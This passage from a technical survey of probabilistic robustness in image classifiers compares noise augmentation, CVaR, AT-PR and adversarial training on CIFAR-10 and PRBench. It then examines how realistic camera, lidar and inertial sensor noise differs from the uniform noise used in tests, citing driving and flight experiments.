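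The smoother penalty also makes it possible to check whether probabilistic robustness really bridges ordinary and strict learning, as Robey and colleagues intended. As ρ approaches zero, the lowest achievable error approaches the lowest strict error, provided the perturbation distribution covers the whole neighbourhood, as uniform noise does. However, the classifiers that achieve it need not be strictly robust. Bungert and colleagues show this with three examples on a line:

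- A has label 0 and makes up 40% of the data.
- B also has label 0 and makes up 20%. It lies inside A's neighbourhood.
- C has label 1 and makes up 40%. Its neighbourhood overlaps B's but not A's.

No classifier can be strictly robust on both B and C, so the lowest strict error is 20%, reached by giving up B. Changing that classifier's answer only at the exact point B leaves the probabilistic error at 20%, because random perturbations of A practically never land there. But an attacker can move A exactly to B, which raises the strict error to 60%. Bungert and colleagues avoid this by using a distribution whose perturbations sometimes land on nearby real examples.

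The smoother penalty allows values of ρ above 1, which Robey and colleagues also tried in training. At the other extreme, as ρ grows, the original error approaches zero for every classifier, even one that is always wrong. The repaired error approaches clean error, so only the repaired version connects the two kinds of learning.

In practice, the repair has made little difference so far. Bungert and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with both versions and perturbed each misclassified image 100 times. For the vast majority, all 100 copies were misclassified, but a few images were misclassified only when undisturbed or nearly so. The repaired version should rule these out in theory, but they occurred about as often with it as with the original. Bungert and colleagues attribute this to estimating the penalty from a limited number of random samples. The two versions differed in clean accuracy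 by at most about one percentage point, and neither was consistently better.

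## Training for probabilistic robustness and what the experiments show

The simplest way to train for probabilistic robustness is to add random noise to the training images. Networks trained this way keep nearly all of their clean accuracy, and when the noise at test time is small, they classify more images correctly than adversarially trained networks do. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with small networks matches noise training only when the test noise is about three times as large as the perturbations both methods trained on. More elaborate methods have not consistently outperformed plain noise. Networks trained only on random perturbations remain defenceless against strong attacks.

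### Averaging over random perturbations

Noise augmentation chooses the weights θ that minimise the average over training examples of

E[L(x + δ, y; θ)], with δ drawn from the perturbation distribution D.

One new draw per image at each step is usually enough, because the network meets every image again and again with different noise.

Rare failures have little effect on the average loss. If a model misclassifies 2% of an image's perturbations with a loss of 1 each, they add only 0.02 to the image's average loss. Yet the model fails the probabilistic standard on this image at a tolerance of 1%. The next method concentrates on these rare failures.

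### Training on the worst share of losses

Robey and colleagues aim to minimise the number of images that a classifier gets wrong under more than a share ρ of their perturbations. Gradient descent cannot minimise this number directly, because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves it the same and so doesn't show which way to adjust them. They instead minimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that here equals the mean loss over the worst share ρ of each image's perturbations.

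Suppose ten perturbations of an image give eight losses of 0.1, one of 1 and one of 3. The average is 0.48 and the maximum is 3. With ρ = 0.2, CVaR is the mean of the two highest losses, which is 2. A formula gives the same answer without sorting:

CVaR = the minimum over α of α + (1/ρ) · E[max(L(x + δ, y; θ) − α, 0)].

Setting α = 1 gives 1 + 0.2/0.2 = 2, while α = 0 gives 2.4 and α = 3 gives 3. The best α is a threshold that separates the worst losses from the rest. If ρ is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average and the method becomes noise augmentation. As ρ approaches zero, CVaR approaches the highest loss that has any probability of occurring.

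For each batch of images, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw M random perturbations of each image and compute the loss on each.
2. Find the share s of losses that are at least α, and replace α with α − η(1 − s/ρ), where η is a small step size. This raises α if too many losses exceed it and lowers α if too few do.
3. Repeat the first two steps T times with new perturbations.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the amount by which losses exceed α. Perturbations with losses below α have no influence.

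The number of samples, M, limits what a small ρ can achieve. With M = 20, which Zhang and colleagues used in PRBench following the original experiments, the worst 5% of losses is a single loss. Any smaller ρ selects the same loss, and in thousands of dimensions the highest loss from 20 random draws is far below the highest an attacker could find.

### The original CIFAR-10 results

Robey and colleagues trained and tested networks with uniform noise of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The table's figures include all test images, even those that a network misclassifies without noise.

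| Training | Clean | Mean under noise | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.01) | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 86.35% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Noise augmentation | 94.21% | 91.15% | 86.35% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| CVaR | 93.82% | 93.77% | 91.45% | 88.55% | 0.71% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 84.15% | 83.18% | 82.32% | 47.07% |

CVaR training lowers clean accuracy by about half a point, whereas adversarial training lowers it by ten. At a tolerance of 1%, the CVaR network is 6.2 points ahead of the adversarially trained one. It leads DALE, the best variant of adversarial training that Robey and colleagues tried, by 5.65 points (DALE reaches 82.90%), although they report a lead of more than six points over every other method.

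They also report that the lead grows as the tolerance tightens. The lead over ordinary training does grow, from 5.1 points at ρ = 0.1 to 9.4 at ρ = 0.01, but the lead over the adversarially trained network in the table shrinks from 8.3 points to 6.2. The adversarially trained network loses less than a point between the two tolerances, so nearly all of its failures are images it gets wrong even without noise. It might overtake the CVaR network at a much smaller tolerance, but 100 random draws per image are too few to test this.

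An attacker can change almost every correct answer of a network trained with CVaR, as we would expect from the geometry of random noise.

The results on other image sets are less striking. On SVHN, the CVaR network has the highest clean accuracy (95.00%). Its ProbAcc(0.01) is 91.74%, compared with 89.42% for ordinary training and 83.82% for adversarial training. On MNIST, CVaR beats adversarial training by only 0.2 points (98.54% to 98.34%).

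Noise augmentation made no difference on CIFAR-10, which is puzzling. Training on the same kind of noise used in the test should help at least a little, and in later experiments it helped a lot.

### Looking for wide failing regions

AT-PR, published in 2025, keeps the structure of adversarial training but favours adversarial examples from wide regions over those with the highest loss. Suppose an image's neighbourhood contains a narrow region where the loss reaches 5 and a wide one where it reaches only 2. Ordinary adversarial training targets the narrow region because its loss is higher. Random noise is more likely to land in the wide region, so removing that region should improve probabilistic robustness more.

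Zhang and colleagues describe the procedure in three steps:

1. Run several attacks on the same image from different starting points. They used five in PRBench.
2. From each adversarial example found, search for the decision boundary to estimate how far the surrounding failing region extends.
3. Train on the example with the largest surrounding region in which every input fails.

A region's width is only a rough guide to its probability, because in thousands of dimensions even the widest failing region may contain a negligible share of the perturbations. We therefore need experiments to tell whether the method works.

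### PRBench

PRBench is the largest comparison so far, with 229 networks, 13 training methods, seven image sets and ten network designs. For the main tests, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with perturbations of up to 8/255 (about 0.03), then tested them with uniform noise at that radius and at 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 (about 31 grey levels).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually gives higher probabilistic robustness (PR) than methods designed for it. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18, which is a fairly small network, has a PR of 99.63% at radius 0.03 and 94.85% at 0.12 with standard adversarial training, compared with 99.12% and 70.48% with noise augmentation and 98.67% and 68.27% with CVaR. They cautiously suggest a "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for separate PR training methods.

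The suggestion rests on a score that leaves out images the network misclassifies without noise. Standard adversarial training classifies 83.83% of clean images correctly and noise augmentation 94.17%, so their PR figures cover different sets of images. The adversarially trained network is probably scored on easier images, because its score leaves out many that the other network classifies correctly.

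Multiplying PR by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all test images that a network gets right under noise. In the table below, KL-PGD is a variant of adversarial training from PRBench. It uses perturbations chosen to change the network's output probabilities most, rather than to maximize the loss on the true label.

| Training | Clean | Radius 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
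| Ordinary | 94.85% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.32% | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 88.7% | 78.9% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 82.4% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 87.2% | 85.7% | 84.5% | 82.9% |

At radius 0.03, the ranking is almost the reverse of the ranking by PR. Uniform noise augmentation is nearly ten points ahead of standard adversarial training, and ordinary training is nine points ahead. Noise causes errors on about 0.8% of all images with noise augmentation and 0.3% with adversarial training, but adversarial training's error rate on clean images is ten points higher.

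At 0.12, adversarial training leads uniform noise augmentation by 13 points. The products are slightly too low because they omit images that a network gets wrong without noise but sometimes right with it. Including them cannot change the order at 0.12, because noise augmentation would reach only 72.2% even if it got every such image right.

PR measures how reliably noise leaves a correct answer unchanged, which helps an engineer find out whether noise is causing a system's errors. Accuracy over all images measures how often the answer is right. This matters more when choosing a network for use, because misreading a road sign is just as dangerous in perfect conditions as it is when noise causes the mistake.

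### Noise size and training radius

The ranking of uniform noise augmentation and standard adversarial training reverses at a radius of about 0.09, nearly three times the radius used in training. The comparison at 0.12 therefore tests how well each method copes with noise much stronger than it was trained on. An engineer who expected such noise would normally train on it, but PRBench has no network trained on uniform noise of up to 0.12.

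The Gaussian row gives an idea of what stronger training noise would do. At the same nominal radius, PRBench's Gaussian noise is harder than its uniform noise. At 0.12, an ordinary network has a PR of 30.6% under Gaussian noise and 47.1% under uniform noise. Training on Gaussian noise lowers clean accuracy by less than one more point and raises accuracy under uniform noise at 0.12 from 66.4% to 79.6%, about the same as standard adversarial training. At 0.08, its accuracy is well above that of every form of adversarial training in the table.

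When the test noise is also Gaussian, Gaussian noise augmentation falls behind standard adversarial training at radius 0.12, though not at 0.08. By the same multiplication, it classifies 86.1% of images correctly at 0.08, compared with 81.0% for adversarial training, and 65.8% at 0.12, compared with 76.7%.

On other image sets and networks, adversarial training may not catch up within the range tested. The next table again shows approximate accuracy over all images, with uniform noise in both training and testing.

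| Image set and network | Noise augmentation, 0.03 | Adversarial, 0.03 | Noise augmentation, 0.12 | Adversarial, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.3% | 83.5% | 66.4% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 94.4% | 86.3% | 69.3% | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Large | 97.6% | 87.0% | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| SVHN, WideResNet-28-10 | 96.1% | 91.7% | 93.0% | 90.4% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 64.0% | 49.8% | 48.7% | 46.4% |

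ViT-Large is a 307-million-parameter transformer pretrained on other images. Even without noise augmentation, it gets about 86.7% of CIFAR-10 images right at 0.12, slightly more than the adversarially trained version. On TinyImageNet, the adversarially trained version has a much higher PR at 0.12 (92.7% against 74.3%), but its clean accuracy is only 50.1% against 65.5%, so it still gets fewer images right.

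These figures count against the bold hypothesis when the noise is small or adversarial training loses a lot of clean accuracy. The hypothesis is more plausible when the noise is strong or unpredictable. It could also become more plausible as adversarial training improves, because PRBench does not include the very large networks and hundreds of millions of synthetic images that have brought the best robust networks close to ordinary clean accuracy.

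Adversarial training ranks highest on PRBench's composite score, which gives equal weight to clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, two measures of probabilistic robustness, generalisation gaps and training time. A developer concerned only with sensor noise has no reason to weight accuracy under attack, and would probably give clean accuracy far more weight. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that different applications call for different weights.

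### Why adversarial training helps against noise

Adversarial training improves PR without using random noise because an attack reaches much further towards a flat boundary than noise does. If a boundary depends equally on all the values of a CIFAR-10 image and an attack of 8/255 cannot reach it, the boundary is at least about 25 standard deviations away, even for uniform noise of up to 0.12. However, an attacker can still easily reach some boundaries that noise hardly ever crosses.

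In PRBench, ResNet-18 networks trained with uniform noise and with CVaR both have 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while standard adversarial training reaches 46.34%. The CVaR network keeps 33.45% accuracy under a 20-step attack that follows the slope of the loss, but it has 0% under another 20-step attack with a different objective. Its apparent robustness to the first attack therefore probably comes from a loss surface with misleading slopes.

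### How well the special methods hold up

The two sets of experiments give closely matching results for adversarial training but not for CVaR. The table compares ProbAcc(0.01) on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 over all test images, with the PRBench figures multiplied by clean accuracy.

| Training | Original experiments | PRBench, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.2% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 79.2% | 89.4% |
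| CVaR | 88.6% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial | 82.3% | 82.2% |

In the original experiments, CVaR is nine points better than noise augmentation, but in PRBench it is six points worse. The CVaR network in PRBench also has four points less clean accuracy than the original one, which suggests its settings were not ideal. The original noise-augmented network may also have had poor settings, since it gained nothing from the noise. The two methods' best results are within a point of each other, at 88.6% and 89.4%, so there is no good evidence yet that concentrating on the worst losses improves on plain noise augmentation.

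AT-PR looks better than standard adversarial training in PRBench. On the ResNet-18, its clean accuracy is 2.5 points higher and its PR is slightly higher, though its accuracy under AutoAttack is 2.3 points lower. But KL-PGD does at least as well as AT-PR in about a sixth of the training time. It has higher clean accuracy, slightly more correct answers at every noise level, and 44.77% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.01% for AT-PR. The benefit of AT-PR therefore need not come from searching for wide regions.

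A separate comparison in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Andi Zhang et al., 2026) found no benefit from AT-PR over standard adversarial training. A ResNet-18 trained with AT-PR on CIFAR-10 reached 80.33% clean accuracy, compared with 82.00% for standard adversarial training, and the two had almost the same PR at radius 0.10.

### Probabilistic adversarial training

The 2026 method starts from a link between average loss and PR. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, which is −ln q when the network gives the correct class probability q. If a wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one, q is at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If a share P of perturbations fail, the average loss is therefore at least 0.69P, which means that

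PR ≥ 1 − (average loss under noise) / 0.69.

An image with an average loss of 0.0069 fails on at most 1% of perturbations. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this bound and use it as their training objective. Noise augmentation already minimises the same average loss, but they estimate it in a more roundabout way, by generating adversarial examples and giving the extreme ones less weight:

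1. Start from an image of pure random noise for each training image.
2. Take 100 steps that add a little noise and then move the image so as to lower 0.3 · (squared distance from the training image) − 0.42 · (loss). This pulls it towards the training image while also favouring a high loss.
3. Give each resulting image a weight proportional to exp(−β · loss), so that images with higher losses count for less.
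4. Adjust the network's weights to lower the weighted loss over the batch.

In theory, the weights exactly cancel the preference for high losses. Zhang and colleagues prove that if β is 0.42 and the method uses many adversarial examples of the same image, the result approaches the gradient of the average loss under random noise. Noise augmentation estimates the same gradient from one random draw.

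The practical version generates only one adversarial example per image, and β = 0.42 would then make the network ignore its most difficult images. Zhang and colleagues therefore set β to 0.001. An image with a loss of 5 then gets a weight only half a per cent lower than one with a loss of 0, so the weighting has almost no effect.

The sampling also departs from the theory. It is based on Langevin dynamics, which draws random samples by combining downhill steps with noise. At the experiments' step size of 0.3, standard Langevin dynamics adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.77 at each step, but the experiments used 0.001. With so little noise, the procedure is close to an ordinary attack that penalizes distance instead of setting a fixed limit on it.

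The resulting networks withstand strong random noise better than networks trained with standard adversarial training, but they are easier to attack. The table shows probabilistic robustness (PR) at a radius of 0.20, or 51 grey levels, and accuracy under a 20-step attack of up to 8/255.

| Image set and network | PR, adversarial | PR, new method | Under attack, adversarial | Under attack, new method |
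|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 77.03% | 80.62% | 45.80% | 32.53% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-50-2 | 79.98% | 82.19% | 46.54% | 31.94% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 46.90% | 59.78% | 22.48% | 17.50% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-50-2 | 58.99% | 67.12% | 24.04% | 17.26% |

Clean accuracy is within two points of standard adversarial training in every case, so these gains do not come from scoring fewer images. The gains shrink to between 0.2 and 1.5 points at a radius of 0.10. Even at 0.20, the new method is only 0.3 to 3.5 points ahead of the best other method in each row.

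Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the weights. Removing them lowered PR at 0.20 from 67.12% to 63.98% for the larger CIFAR-100 network but made almost no difference for the smaller one (59.78% and 59.83%). The weights differ by only about half a per cent, so they are unlikely to have caused a three-point change. Chance differences between training runs are a more plausible explanation, and the published scores have no error ranges to rule this out.

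Another result suggests large differences between runs. When Zhang and colleagues added their weighting to adversarial training with a one-step attack, accuracy under the 20-step attack rose from 0% to 42.63% for one CIFAR-10 network but stayed near zero for the other. They call the one-step results irregular and suggest that a single step explores too little of the neighbourhood for the weights to work.

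None of the networks was trained with noise augmentation, so the most important comparison is missing. At a radius of 0.10, a ResNet-18 trained with the new method classifies about 78.8% of all CIFAR-10 images correctly. The ResNet-18 in PRBench that was trained on Gaussian noise classifies 86.0% correctly under uniform noise and 77.9% under Gaussian noise. The two experiments differ in training settings and possibly in test noise, so their results are not directly comparable, but they do suggest that plain noise augmentation could match the new method at this radius.

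### Training time and generalisation

Noise augmentation also takes by far the least compute of these methods. The table gives PRBench's figures for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The generalisation gap is the difference in percentage points between a score on the training images and the same score on the test images. The table shows this gap for uniform noise at radius 0.03 and for a 20-step attack.

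| Training | Seconds per epoch | Time for 100 epochs | Gap under noise | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 5 minutes | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Uniform noise | 3 | 5 minutes | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| CVaR | 61 | 1 hour 42 minutes | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| KL-PGD | 27 | 45 minutes | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Adversarial | 30 | 50 minutes | 11.4 | 25.0 |
| AT-PR | 160 | 4 hours 27 minutes | 11.7 | 27.4 |

Robey and colleagues describe CVaR training as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training, but here it takes twice as long because it runs the network on many random perturbations of every image. Probabilistic adversarial training, on a different graphics processor, takes about seven minutes per epoch (one pass through the training images), or nearly 12 hours for 100 epochs. Its 100 sampling steps per image account for much of that time.

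Ordinary training and noise augmentation produce small gaps between training and test accuracy under attack because the networks fail on both sets of images, not because they generalise well. The gaps under noise are more informative. Standard adversarial training has more than twice the gap of noise augmentation, which fits the evidence that strict robustness needs more training images.

These gaps cannot be differences in the PR score used in the rest of the benchmark. Standard adversarial training has a PR of 99.63% on the test images, so adding its 11.4-point gap would put its PR on the training images above 100%. The gaps make sense if they are calculated over all images, with accuracy under noise falling from about 95% on training images to 83.5% on test images. Most of the gap would then reflect the ordinary difference in clean accuracy rather than noise.

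Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the larger gaps. A small change in a network's weights can move the worst perturbation to a very different place, so the direction of the training update can change abruptly. This adds a term to their upper bound on the generalisation gap that does not vanish as the number of training images grows. They prove that CVaR and noise augmentation avoid this term. The measurements are consistent with the theory, although an upper bound alone cannot show that the actual gap is larger.

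The same theory may explain why some forms of adversarial training generalise better than others. Several variants penalise differences between the network's outputs on the original and perturbed images, which can make the loss change more smoothly during training. One of them, adversarial logit pairing, reduces the gap to 5.3 points under noise and 8.4 under attack. But its clean accuracy is only 73.98%, so its test accuracy at radius 0.03 is about 20 points lower than that of noise augmentation.

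## Sensor noise as a perturbation distribution

A probabilistic guarantee holds only for the noise distribution it assumes. Most researchers assume independent noise of equal strength at every pixel. In a finished camera image, the noise depends on brightness and camera settings, and it is correlated between neighbouring pixels. Because of these differences, the actual failure rate can be one in hundreds when the calculated rate is one in millions. Engineers who don't know the distribution can use the lowest PR over a set of possible distributions, but they need to justify leaving any out. If they leave none out, the lowest PR is the same as strict robustness.

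### Noise in the camera sensor

During an exposure, each pixel of a camera sensor turns incoming photons into electrons. The camera's circuits then measure the charge, amplify it and round the result to a whole number.

Shot noise comes from the light itself. Photons arrive at random moments, so a pixel under constant light collects a slightly different number of electrons each time. If the average is N, the count follows a Poisson distribution, which has a variance of N. Read noise comes from the circuits. It roughly follows a bell curve and does not depend on the light. With a read noise of r electrons, the total noise has a standard deviation of

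√(N + r²).

A pixel's circuits might add 5 electrons of read noise. If the pixel collects 100 electrons on average, its total noise is √(100 + 5²), or about 11 electrons, which is 11% of the signal. If it collects 10,000, the noise is √(10,000 + 5²), or about 100 electrons, which is 1% of the signal. The noise is about nine times as large in the brighter light, but much smaller relative to the signal. At 10 electrons, the noise is 59% of the signal and is mostly read noise.

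Amplification multiplies both signal and noise. *FBI-Denoiser* (2021) therefore gives the variance of a pixel value as α²N + σ², where α is the amplification and σ the read noise after amplification. Many researchers replace the Poisson distribution with a Gaussian of the same variance. This works well in bright light, but when the sensor collects only a few electrons, the true distribution is lopsided because the count cannot fall below zero.

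Some sensor errors repeat from one picture to the next. *A Bayesian Hyperprior Approach for Joint Image Denoising and Interpolation* (2017) models small fixed differences in how strongly individual pixels respond to light. If a pixel responds 1% too strongly, its error is 1 electron at the dark level above and 100 electrons at the bright level, as large as the shot noise there. Averaging many pictures reduces shot noise but not these fixed errors.

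Sensors also read out their pixels row by row, which can raise or lower the values of a whole row together. *Estimating Fine-Grained Noise Model via Contrastive Learning* (2022) lists this row noise as one of the four most important kinds, with shot noise, read noise and a constant colour bias. *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (2020) studies row noise in car cameras by varying the electrical noise on the sensor's power supply, and notes that noise can dominate the image at night.

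Rounding, or quantisation, adds an error of up to half a step, with a standard deviation of 0.29 steps. The error is usually negligible in raw files with 16,384 levels, but it matters more in ordinary images with 256.

Engineers can measure most of these quantities, but each measurement applies only to one camera at one setting. *RAW-Domain Degradation Models for Realistic Smartphone Super-Resolution* (2026) fits a separate noise model for each colour channel and ISO level (the camera's amplification setting). Calibration usually covers only a few ISO levels, so the researchers had to interpolate for the many levels in between. Some cameras, including the iPhone 11 Pro's, also suppress or change the noise even in raw files, depending on the scene, according to *SNIC* (2025).

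### How processing spreads the noise

In raw sensor data, the noise in one pixel is nearly independent of the noise in the next, but it becomes correlated when the camera turns the data into a picture. Most sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, and a step called demosaicing estimates the other two from nearby pixels. Suppose it estimates a missing green value by averaging the four green pixels around it, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ. The noise in the estimate has standard deviation σ/2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the noise in each of the four pixels, because it contains a quarter of each one's error.

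*Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) describes how the later steps change the noise. White balance multiplies each colour by a different factor, so the noise increases by a different amount in each. Gamma correction, which brightens dark tones, increases it further, and afterwards the noise no longer rises steadily with brightness. JPEG compression then reduces the noise.

Compression also seems to make the noise in different colour channels more correlated. *Noise-Level Estimation from Single Color Image Using Correlations Between Textures* (2019) averaged 20 photographs of a still scene and subtracted the average from one of them to isolate its noise. The correlation between the noise in different colour channels was about 0.002 in the raw file, 0.09 in an uncompressed picture and 0.5 in a JPEG.

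*A Generative Model for Digital Camera Noise Synthesis* (2023) found that noise correlation between pixels falls to almost zero beyond immediate neighbours. Drawing noise independently for each pixel is therefore realistic for raw data but not for processed images.

Even short-range correlation can make rare failures much more common. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, independent Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel value crosses a flat boundary five standard deviations away only about once in 3.5 million draws. If each pixel's noise has a correlation of 0.25 with that of its eight neighbours, and the classifier's decision depends on a broad pattern of light and dark, neighbouring errors partly add up instead of cancelling out. The noise variance towards the boundary is then 1 + 8 × 0.25 = 3 times as large, so the boundary is only 2.9 standard deviations away and noise crosses it about once in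 500 draws.

Row noise of the same strength would be much worse because it shifts all the pixels in a row together. In an image 64 pixels wide, this makes the noise's standard deviation in the direction of such a boundary eight times as large, and 27% of draws would cross it. Correlation between pixel errors can also improve robustness, because a classifier that relies on contrasts between adjacent pixels is less sensitive to errors those pixels share.

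### Lidar and inertial sensors

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light, and its errors depend on the scene, including the distance and angle of the surface. *Assessing the Robustness of LiDAR, Radar and Depth Cameras Against Ill-Reflecting Surfaces* (2023) tested a unit with a 10-metre range and found that its average error stayed below 5 cm up to 8.5 metres, then grew sharply. *Self-Supervised Depth Correction of Lidar Measurements from Map Consistency Loss* (2023) measured errors of 10 cm when the beam struck a board at about 80 degrees from head-on, but the angle had no visible effect on errors for a white board 5.3 metres away.

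An error caused by the angle pushes the reading in a consistent direction. *Lidar Measurement Bias Estimation via Return Waveform Modelling* (2018) reports that models without such a bias need too large a random noise term to compensate. A bell curve can also have the wrong shape. *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns* (Rife and Li, 2026) explains that a beam that touches two surfaces may return the distance to either one at random. If a beam clips a sign at 10 metres and hits a wall at 15, the readings cluster around those two distances, so a bell curve centred on 12.5 metres would fit neither cluster.

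Inertial sensors measure rotation and acceleration. *Tutorial on Aided Inertial Navigation Systems* (2026) models their error as independent noise plus a bias that wanders slowly. The bias matters because navigation systems add up the readings over time. A constant error of 0.01 degrees per second becomes 0.6 degrees after a minute, whereas independent errors partly cancel out. *Towards Learning-Based Gyrocompassing* (2023) found that averaging a gyroscope's readings over a longer period reduced the error only up to about 250 seconds.

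Simulators can miss this drift. *Beyond Shallow-Water Photorealism* (2026) compared more than nine hours of data from a real inertial sensor with the output of an underwater-robot simulator. The simulator produced almost pure independent noise with negligible drift, and the researchers had to add a drift model to reproduce the sensor's behaviour.

### What noise in a fixed ball leaves out

Uniform noise of up to 8 grey levels has a standard deviation of 4.6 levels at every pixel, regardless of brightness. This can be a poor fit for sensor noise, as the two pixels above show. If 10,000 electrons produce white (level 255) and the camera applies no further processing, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 levels at the dark pixel and 2.6 at the bright one. The uniform model therefore overstates the noise by a factor of about 16 at the dark pixel and nearly 2 at the bright one.

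At night, the camera amplifies the signal. If 100 electrons produce white, their 11% noise is about 28 grey levels, six times the noise in the uniform model. Nearly four in five draws would change the pixel by more than 8 levels and fall outside the neighbourhood. The same test can therefore be too strict in daylight and much too lenient at night, and it does not reveal failures concentrated in badly lit parts of a picture, where a pedestrian might be.

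Researchers often use simple noise to represent other kinds of disturbance. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) adds Gaussian noise of a fixed strength to represent both sensor noise and environmental variation. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) gives rain, fog and lens flare as reasons to test a driving system's robustness, but then adds Gaussian noise to its lidar readings. Rain produces false detections and hides real objects, rather than slightly disturbing every lidar beam as Gaussian noise does.

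The noise also changes during a journey. Hasegawa and Katano (2026), in *PERSTAT*, point out that light changes abruptly at a tunnel and that noise rises with the camera's amplification. They tested programs that remove noise from car-camera images, using five kinds of noise at three strengths. One kind began as shot and read noise in raw data, which a simulated camera then correlated across pixels and colours. In its worst condition, their own method was 8.2 decibels behind the best method for that condition. Each of the other 16 was at least 10.5 decibels behind in its worst condition, which means about 11 times the squared error. Good results on one kind of noise are therefore weak evidence about another, at least for noise removal.

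### Experiments on driving and flight

Physically modelled noise can expose failures that a collection of real photographs misses. In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) tested a program that finds people in raw images. They scored it by mean average precision, which combines the share of people found with the share of detections that are correct. In real photographs, the score hardly changed with the light, but fewer than 100 of the 9,650 people in the test images were dark enough to average under 100 electrons per pixel.

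Pais and colleagues then darkened images of 500 brightly lit people to a series of light levels, adding the shot and read noise the sensor would produce at each level. The score fell from 30% at 1,000 electrons per pixel to 10% or less at 10 electrons. Below 3.5 electrons, the program detected no one. Because they kept the amplification fixed, the images became darker as well as noisier, so the experiment does not show how much of the fall was due to noise alone.

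The researchers also compared the artificial images with real ones. In three rounds of 500 pairs each, they darkened images of well-lit people to match real images of people in low light, and adjusted the amplification to match. The program scored about the same on both sets. Its scores were further from the real ones when the images were dimmed without correcting the noise. This is good evidence for the noise model, although the two sets still differed on the strictest measures of how precisely the program located people.

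Realistic noise helps in training too. *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (2025) trained copies of a small object detector on different kinds of artificial low-light noise and tested them on real photos taken with a Sony camera at its highest ISO setting. The copy trained on the pipeline's more detailed noise model had the highest precision at every threshold.

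Other driving and flight experiments still use plain Gaussian noise. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested a 10-billion-parameter driving model on 1,996 scenes. The model plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds, with an average error of 2.00 metres on clean images. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels, which they consider typical of a camera sensor, added 0.01 metres to that error, and noise of 70 levels added 0.30 metres.

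Individual paths changed more than the averages suggest. Priyadershi and Frtunikj also measured how far noise moved each planned path, combining the shifts at all 64 points into one distance. That distance exceeded 5 metres in 18.8% of scenes at the lowest noise level and 70.6% at the highest. Spread evenly, 5 metres is about 0.6 metres at each point. Many of these changes evidently made the plan no worse on average, so a small average effect does not mean that the noise leaves the system's plans unchanged.

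*SAVER* (2024) examined a network that steers a taxiing Cessna using pictures from a camera on its wing. The aircraft started 5 metres from the runway's centreline. With Gaussian noise on every pixel, the system had less than a 90% chance of bringing it within 1 metre of the line.

Failures can become rarer as noise increases. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the lidar readings of a simulated parking system, with 1,000 runs per test. In one scene with cars on both sides, the system chose a dangerous hard acceleration to the left in up to 11% of runs. Above a noise level of 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1, it made such choices less often because the car more often stayed where it was. Testing only the strongest expected noise could therefore miss the highest failure rate, although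 a noise level of 0.6 is far beyond an error of a few centimetres.

### Blur, dirt, weather and faults

A sensor noise model does not cover corruptions such as motion blur, mud on the lens, fog and broken pixels, which change the image in structured ways that shot and read noise almost never produce. Some of these also stay in place from frame to frame.

These disturbances can matter more than noise. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that poor light, such as from fog or a low sun, affected driving perception the most. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) simulated faults in the lens, colour filter, sensor and image processor. In one group of faults, average precision fell from 87% to 60% for the least affected single-camera detector and from 89% to 57% for the most affected. For lidar, *What happens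 to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) measured range errors that grew as visibility fell and target distance increased.

The definition of PR allows a distribution that includes fog or dirt, but such a distribution is hard to justify. A laboratory can measure read noise in an afternoon, whereas the probability that mud will cover a particular part of a lens depends on roads, seasons and how often someone cleans the car.

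Photographs taken under controlled conditions avoid the need for a formula. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes ImageNet-ES, a set of 202,000 photographs of 2,000 pictures on a screen, taken with different camera settings and with the lights on or off. Existing digital alterations did not reproduce the changes in these images. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the successor to ImageNet-ES uses printed pictures, six kinds of lighting and 27 combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. But the settings alter exposure and sharpness as well as noise, so these images test the camera's overall effect rather than noise alone. They also don't show how often a deployed camera would use each setting.

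### When the distribution is unknown

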